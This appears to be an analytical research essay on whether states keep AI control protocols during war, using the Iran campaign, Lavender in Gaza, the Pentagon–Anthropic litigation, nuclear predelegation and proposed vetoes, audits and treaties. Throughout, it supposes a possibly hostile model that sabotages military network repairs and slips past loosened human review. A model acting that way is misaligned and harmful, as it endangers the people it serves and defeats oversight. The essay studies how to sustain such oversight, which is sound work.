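On the first day of the war, an American missile strike hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show that the site had been converted to civilian use, and that it had reached an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause, and attributed the mistake to human error in wartime.

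The strike shows a weakness in human review, though it is not evidence of a hostile model and AI may not have contributed to it at all. An officer who checked the target against the same outdated map would have approved it, however long they looked. The reviewers in the earlier example would have the same problem if they judged a model's repairs using only a network diagram drawn by the model.

### Approval times in Gaza

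Israel's war in Gaza had already raised doubts about quick human approval of AI-generated targets. Tech Brew reports that a former chief of staff of the Israeli military said one of its AI systems could generate about 100 targets a day, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a different system, Lavender, in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. Lavender marked people as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that they treated its output almost as an order. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

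According to this account, the officers knew that about 10 per cent of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Checking that the target was male would catch few of those mistakes, since a man with no connection to Hamas would also pass the check.

The Israeli military denied the report's main claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database that helped analysts compare intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would comply with international law and military rules.

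The denial is partly about what procedures required, and the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be right on that point. The two accounts also conflict over the system's purpose. The officers spoke anonymously, and the approval records that might settle the matter are secret.

The officers also described a safeguard that the military loosened during a war. They said Lavender at first only assisted other intelligence work. About two weeks into the war, after analysts checked a few hundred of its identifications and found about 90 per cent correct, the military allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence each time. Testing the system before relying on it thus helped justify weaker checks afterwards. Accuracy of 90 per cent may be good when people investigate each suggestion, but it is alarming when they only confirm the target's sex.

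### More suppliers and NSPM-11

On 1 May, after the 38-day air campaign, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Michael later said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

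Having more suppliers also makes it easier to stop using a suspected model, but every new model needs its own tests. If each of the eight suppliers released a new version every ten weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the autumn, evaluators would have to examine about 42 versions a year, compared with about 5 from a single supplier.

Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity to match. They think the removal of many of the old barriers was overdue, but argue that the department has not built replacements. General-purpose models change often and do many different tasks, so a single test of one version reveals less than it did for older military software.

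They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do much better, but the wide range supports their point that reliability on one task is a poor guide to reliability on another. They also warn that people may put too much trust in a confidently worded recommendation with precise coordinates.

Trump gave further support to rapid adoption on 5 June, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to Kane and Chaudhry, he called for removing unnecessary barriers and required agencies to deploy new models within a month. He also made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and should follow the law. But he did not name an office responsible for assurance or fund it.

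The Pentagon could answer that it never stopped testing. The California court found that cloud companies and the department tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and that Anthropic did not supervise those tests. Stanley said in May, according to DefenseScoop, that his office was also making sure that delays over security authorisations were "all taken care of" for the new suppliers. Neither fact shows how thoroughly anyone tested the replacements. The department also struggled to move quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

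Michael said that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models, and that it had moved its work on Maven months earlier. He said users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster.

### The conflicting court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled preliminarily in its favor. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* said the administration was reportedly complying by letting government employees and contractors continue to use Claude.

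On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict". The war thus gave them a reason to leave the Pentagon's decision in place.

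The courts then reached different final decisions.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered by the law | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to disrupt its function |
| Reason for the government's action | Unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism | Anthropic's refusal to accept an essential contract term |
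| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | Pentagon may exclude Claude |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The broader law, at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), did not require the judges to find that Anthropic was an enemy. They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its motives did not matter. Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

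The two courts also disagreed about the danger. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The D.C. Circuit's majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial version of Claude, and found no sign of malice. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

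The majority's point about new versions is good and applies to every AI supplier. In court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three appeal judges stressed at the May hearing how unpredictable such models are. If unpredictability is the danger, replacing Claude with seven or eight other unpredictable models does not remove it, though a control protocol for all of them might reduce it.

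Both laws required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record showing which measures he had considered. He could, for example, have limited Claude's access to the most sensitive systems or had another model check its work. The appeals court accepted that he could stop using Claude entirely to avoid the delay and expense of examining each use separately. A government in a hurry may find it easier to exclude a model it distrusts than to design limits for it, provided it has another model to use.

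Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. She thought the law covered subversive and deceptive acts, not a company openly enforcing restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

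On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

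### What loosened and what held

Anthropic never gave up its two restrictions, but they stopped limiting the Pentagon once it had moved its work to other suppliers. Shah and colleagues' warning about incautious competitors applies here, since one company's restraint achieves little if its customer can go elsewhere. The other suppliers may have kept some limits of their own. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic and had reportedly agreed on a safety layer. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal message, though he was not an impartial judge of a rival.

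It is harder to tell whether testing became weaker. Hegseth shortened the time for it and made requirements easier to waive, but there is no public count of the tests officials skipped. The strategy left legal requirements in force, and the Pentagon says people still approve targets. The courts remained willing to review the government's actions, although the appeals court gave the Pentagon broad freedom.

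These changes began before the war. Hegseth issued his strategy 50 days before the bombing started, and Trump announced the ban one day before it. Officials may already have been preparing for war, and the operation in Venezuela had added to the dispute, but Hegseth justified his policy mainly as part of a long race for military AI. Peacetime rivalry therefore explains the January strategy better than the Iran campaign does. The pressure for speed continued after the campaign, with the Pentagon adding suppliers in May and Trump signing NSPM-11 in June.

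Rivalry may not explain the treatment of Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, and officials could have had that motive without a foreign rival. The appeals court disagreed with her about the motive, so the case only weakly supports the earlier argument that rivalry weakens restraint. Gaza is a closer example of restraints being loosened during a war, if the officers' testimony is accurate, but Israel was not in a close AI race with Hamas.

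The Iran campaign better supports the premise about dependence. Claude stayed in use because the armed forces had built it into their planning, and the Pentagon replaced it only after finding substitutes. The switch took months, but it happened, so dependence on a particular model may be easier to reverse than dependence on AI as a whole.

The case's value as evidence about suspected models depends on whether officials believed their own warnings. Lin doubted that they did, because Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and agencies later discussed using its new model, Mythos. If she was right, the Pentagon was punishing a supplier it did not fear. If officials did fear sabotage, they kept using a suspect model throughout a 38-day bombing campaign and have published no evidence of monitoring it more closely.

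## Arrangements that could keep restraint in place during a crisis

In January 2026, the Pentagon was able to loosen its own rules on testing AI because nobody outside the government had to agree. A state that restrains a model with a control protocol can likewise drop the protocol whenever it likes. Before a crisis, it can make this harder for itself by deciding when exceptions will apply, requiring someone else's consent, letting outsiders see what it does, or making a promise to its rival.

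### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In the 1950s American leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill the president or cut his communications before he could order a response. In May 1957 President Eisenhower approved guidelines that would let senior commanders use nuclear weapons in such an emergency without asking him. He approved detailed instructions in late 1959, and commanders still held this authority during the confrontations of the early 1960s, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

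*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how Eisenhower closely supervised the drafting of the instructions. He did not want any commander to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The instructions listed the attacks that could justify a nuclear response, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. The permission lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Eisenhower expected just six or seven commanders to read the text, and thought giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out".

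The exception was still very wide because it did not require the enemy to use nuclear weapons first. If troops from the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun the Americans in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the instructions to leak and feared that America's allies would then restrict its nuclear weapons or expel its forces. Eisenhower insisted on strict secrecy, so the countries where the weapons might explode had no chance to object. The public learned of the instructions only in the early 1980s.

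Presidents could tighten such permissions as well as grant them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy worried that officers in Turkey and Italy would fire their Jupiter missiles under existing war plans if the Soviet Union attacked them. On 22 October 1962 he had the Joint Chiefs remind the officers not to fire without his specific order, even under attack. In 1968, after the broader permission had existed for about nine years, Lyndon Johnson narrowed the advance instructions so that commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

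### The waiver for urgent military need

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains a more recent planned exception. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Some, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles, are exempt from its special review. The others need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces use them.

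In cases of "urgent military need", any of four officials who help carry out this review may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive it.

Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole, but the separate requirements for testing, legal review and a design that allows human judgement still apply. However, the directive does not define urgent military need, set an end date for a waiver, or require officials to hold the waived review once the emergency is over.

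It is hard to tell whether the waiver has loosened practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or officials had waived it for those that did. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

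NSPM-11 ordered an update to the text within 90 days, by early September 2026, and a yearly review after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. No newer version appears to be public. Yearly reviews should help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give officials regular chances to remove restrictions they dislike.

The directive would not help much in the running example. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, so it would not apply to a model that repairs networks and drafts plans.

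### Whether planned exceptions invite loosening

A planned exception probably limits how far restraint loosens when the people who want to use it cannot cause or merely claim the events that trigger it. An American commander could not cause a Soviet missile launch, and would have had trouble pretending that the president was unreachable. But "urgent military need" is a judgement, and the officials who make it may be the ones who want the weapon. The evidence is thin in both cases, because no commander ever used Eisenhower's permission and nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often it has granted waivers.

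The state at war might allow its protocol to be relaxed if the enemy catches up in AI, but it would learn of this through intelligence reports, which can be wrong. If its main intelligence agency had a 5 per cent chance each week of wrongly reporting that the enemy had caught up, there would be a 74 per cent chance of at least one false report over 26 weeks. An exception that depended on a single report would therefore probably take effect by mistake within six months. If two agencies with the same error rate had to report it in the same week, and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent. In practice agencies often share sources, so their mistakes would not be fully independent.

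### A veto that Britain gave up

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed in Quebec that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented to its use against Japan on 4 July 1945, 12 days before the first atomic test. Britain was also fighting Japan and had little reason to refuse.

Britain's veto might have mattered more after the war, when British and American interests diverged. But when two leading Republican senators learned of the agreement in 1947, they were appalled that a foreign government had a say over American weapons. Britain needed American economic aid and gave up its veto in January 1948. In late 1950, after President Harry Truman mentioned the possible use of the bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a promise to consult Britain. Truman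 gave him an oral assurance, but the Americans kept it out of the published statement.

Britain's veto did little to restrain America, because Britain had no wish to refuse while it shared America's aim, and later it depended too much on American help to keep the veto. A state at war would have a similar problem if it gave a veto to a close ally fighting the same enemy. An official who wants the war won, but whose career does not depend on this month's operations, might be a better choice.

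### Congress and the Pentagon's testing office

Governments can ignore advisers more easily than they can ignore legislatures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons at any time without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require ways for people to stop a system, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

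Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that, if the provision survives, the bill would effectively block an attempt to remove people from decisions to attack. Its survival was still uncertain in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final law.

The bill would rely heavily on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which would have to ensure that weapons work against an enemy that adapts. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A government may not need to abolish a second party it finds inconvenient, because it can leave that party's legal powers in place while cutting the staff needed to use them.

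Lawmakers also disagree about who should have to act in an emergency. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, Klare said the exceptions in two of the proposed bills were very strict because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation, but he conceded that a determined Pentagon would always find a way around Congress. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict would rather have Congress vote to permit a system than let the president waive a rule.

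Chappell's approach makes delay favour restraint. If Congress has to vote before the military can use a system, the restriction stays in place while members argue, whereas if the president can waive the rule and report it afterwards, the system is already in use by the time they object. But a legislature may take weeks to decide something that commanders need decided the same day, and may have to debate military secrets to do it.

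The state at war could compromise by giving a small panel of judges and legislators a veto over dropping the protocol. The members would have security clearances and could meet within hours. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that commanders will ask to drop the protocol during the war, and a 30 per cent chance that the panel will agree if they do. The chance that the protocol is dropped is then 18 per cent. If the government can replace the panel's members, and gets approval that way after half of the refusals, the chance rises to 39 per cent. Fixed terms would help prevent this, as would a rule barring new members from voting on requests made before they joined.

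### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders who cannot refuse a request may still make it harder to loosen a restraint without being noticed. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

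A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Such access can lead to changes. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported gaps in the company's oversight of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

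Both arrangements are voluntary, so comparing them with bank examination makes them look somewhat stronger than they are. The law requires banks to be examined, and the examiners' agencies can order a bank to change what it does. The evaluators cannot order changes, and a company under pressure could end or narrow their access when an agreement expires.

Evaluators with an ordinary employee's access to an AI company would also learn little about military use. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, so they would not have seen them either. To check a protocol in a war, the state would have to put evaluators inside its armed forces and obtain security clearances for them beforehand. It would also have to accept some risk that their reports would reveal a weakness to the enemy.

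### The White House accord and state laws

The US government has begun asking companies for outside audits, and on 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

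State laws are compulsory. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is small for companies of that size. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

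| Arrangement | Voluntary or compulsory | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | The two companies |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Voluntary | Six companies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Compulsory | Large AI developers |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Compulsory | Large AI developers |

None of these arrangements directly governs how armed forces use a model. U.S. states cannot tell the federal military how to fight, and the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Audits could still help the country in the example if a private company built the model it suspects, because an auditor might find something wrong with how the company trained it. But audits would not stop the country from dropping its own protocol.

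### A credible promise to the enemy

If a rival's progress creates pressure to loosen a restraint, an agreement with that rival might reduce that pressure. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries of a related promise, that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. If they believed it, they would have less reason to attack first.

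Their paper identifies two difficulties. AI might make the United States so much more powerful that its present conduct and the penalties it now fears would no longer help predict what it would do. American aims might also change, because new people take office or power changes those already there. Russia's promise to its allies failed in a similar way after the Bolsheviks took power in 1917.

Sacrifices meant to show peaceful intent may not reassure a rival as Gorbachev's troop withdrawals did. If a state expects AI to give it overwhelming power, an aggressive government has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack by its rival. It would therefore be willing to make the same sacrifices as a peaceful government and break its promise later.

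Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word. It might place valuable assets in escrow, for example, and forfeit them if it broke the agreement. Suppose the state at war and its enemy each promise to keep their control protocols and deposit assets worth *E* with a neutral country. If breaking the promise is worth *g*, and the other side has a probability *d* of detecting it, keeping the promise pays when

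*dE* > *g*.

With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a gain of 6, any deposit above 12 is enough. If a more capable model raises the gain to 30, the deposit has to exceed 60. If the gain stays at 6 but the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the deposit has to exceed 120.

Detection is probably the greater obstacle in a war. Patell and Guest explain that to be sure of a guarantee about a state's AI systems, a rival would have to verify the systems it knew about and confirm there were no secret ones. This might require tracking much of the state's computing power. Two countries at war would be very unlikely to let each other's inspectors into the data centres that run their defences.

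According to the paper, the prospects are better with rivals that are unsure whether overwhelming power is possible, or whether the United States wants to use it. These rivals may need only enough reassurance to decide against an attack, and several weak measures together might provide it. Rivals are more likely to be in this position during a tense peace than during a war, so an agreement would have its best chance before the fighting starts. The AI Futures Project has proposed a peacetime agreement for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligent AI until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*.

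### OpenAI, Anthropic and limits on capability

American companies have started discussing limits of their own. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

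Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate and published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because this can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text.

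The exchange is encouraging because two close competitors publicly discussed how to slow down together, but it is far from an agreement, and the companies are not at war. Kaplan's objection would be more serious between enemies, because each would have a strong reason to improve whatever the limit failed to measure.

### Clauses for a competitor that loosens first

Agreements often let a party relax its limits if someone else exceeds them. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed in London to limit new battleships to 35,000 tons, but Japan had walked out of the talks. The treaty allowed members to exceed the limit if a country outside the treaty did, as long as they notified each other of the specific change. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan whether it was building larger ships, and Japan refused to say. It had begun the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than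 60,000 tons, a few months earlier. In June the three governments raised their limit to 45,000 tons.

The clause worked fairly well, since it led to a higher limit instead of no limit, and everyone knew the new limit. But another article let a member at war suspend its obligations entirely.

Some AI developers have written similar clauses into their safety frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

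The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific. The company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, separating the measures it plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. None of the three policies covers an army's decision whether to keep a model under control.

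Such clauses are a reasonable response to Shah and colleagues' warning about incautious competitors. A company that held back alone could also lose its influence over the industry. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor should prevent a deliberate race to the bottom.

The rule would not prevent a race caused by mistakes. Suppose two developers both have safeguards at level 5, but each sometimes underestimates the other's. One wrongly believes that its competitor has fallen to 3 and lowers its own to 4. The competitor mistakes the 4 for a 2 and drops to 3. Each has followed the rule based on what it believed, and both are now less safe. In a war, where each side hides its protocols and expects the worst of the other, such mistakes would be more common.

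### When the enemy appears to catch up

Suppose the state's main intelligence agency reports that the enemy's best model now matches the suspected one, and commanders ask to let all 1,000 daily repairs go ahead unchecked.

An agreement with the enemy would probably be the first arrangement to fail. The state could not tell whether the enemy had caught up through better research or by abandoning its own control protocol, and commanders would be inclined to assume it had abandoned the protocol. If the agreement had a competitor clause, they might invoke the clause on that assumption alone.

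The evaluators would still be working, but they could not refuse the commanders' request. They might criticise the decision weeks later, if the government let them publish. The RAISE Act would not help either, because it regulates developers, and the state would be changing how it used a model it already had.

A panel with a veto could refuse a change to the control protocol on the day commanders asked for it. How long the refusal lasted would depend partly on whether commanders needed something from the panel, such as a code required to change the protocol. If they did, they would have to persuade the panel, replace it or have engineers rebuild the system, which might take weeks and would be hard to hide. If the panel could only give advice, commanders could ignore it immediately.

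An exception with clear terms would also keep restraint in place, at least for a while. If the exception required two agencies to agree, the full protocol would stay in force until the second agency had checked the first agency's report. If the second agency confirmed the report, the protocol would loosen only as far as the exception allowed, and perhaps for only 14 days.

The state would do best to combine the exception with the panel's veto, because a frightened government could rewrite the exception if no panel could block the change. The panel would also need the exception, since it would otherwise have to choose between refusing the commanders entirely and letting them do as they liked. A government willing to break its own law could still override both, but it would have to do so openly, and some officials might refuse to help.

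### The danger of losing the war

The strongest argument for flexibility is that a state could keep its protocol and be conquered. It would have guarded against a model that may have been loyal all along, and the victor would decide how to control AI. Nobody can foresee every emergency in peacetime, and a panel that had never been under attack might take too long to understand what was happening. Very strict rules could also lead commanders to bypass them in secret, as happened with the old custody rules for NATO's alert aircraft.

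This is a good argument against only one strict rule, but the state can plan a lower level of use beforehand. Suppose that of the 1,000 daily repairs, 700 are to office networks, 270 are to other military networks and 30 are to the systems that carry orders to fire. In an emergency, the office repairs could go ahead with only the trusted model's approval. Human reviewers would examine all 30 repairs to the systems that carry orders to fire, and the 20 most suspicious repairs to the other military networks. If they approved all 50, 750 repairs would go ahead each day and 250 would wait, compared with 950 waiting if every repair needed human review.

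The plan would give up some safety, because a hostile model could do harm through the office networks. The invented figures below extend the earlier example of a close rival, in which the state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance its model is hostile.

| | Chance of victory if the model is loyal | Chance if it is hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Planned lower level of use | 57% | 45% | 55.8% |
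| No protocol | 60% | 10% | 55% |

The planned level gives the state a slightly better chance than keeping the full protocol or dropping it, and much more protection than dropping it if the model is hostile. Different figures could reverse the small advantage. If the state thought the chance of hostility was below about 8 per cent, it would still do better without a protocol, unless it counted betrayal as worse than defeat.

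Commanders would also need practice to believe that they could fight this way. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching officers to navigate by the stars in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. The state could spend one day a month working at the lower level of use, and occasionally switch the suspected model off. It would complete fewer repairs on those days, and the enemy might attack on one of them. But its reviewers would learn which 250 repairs could safely wait, and its staff would still know how to write a supply plan without the model.
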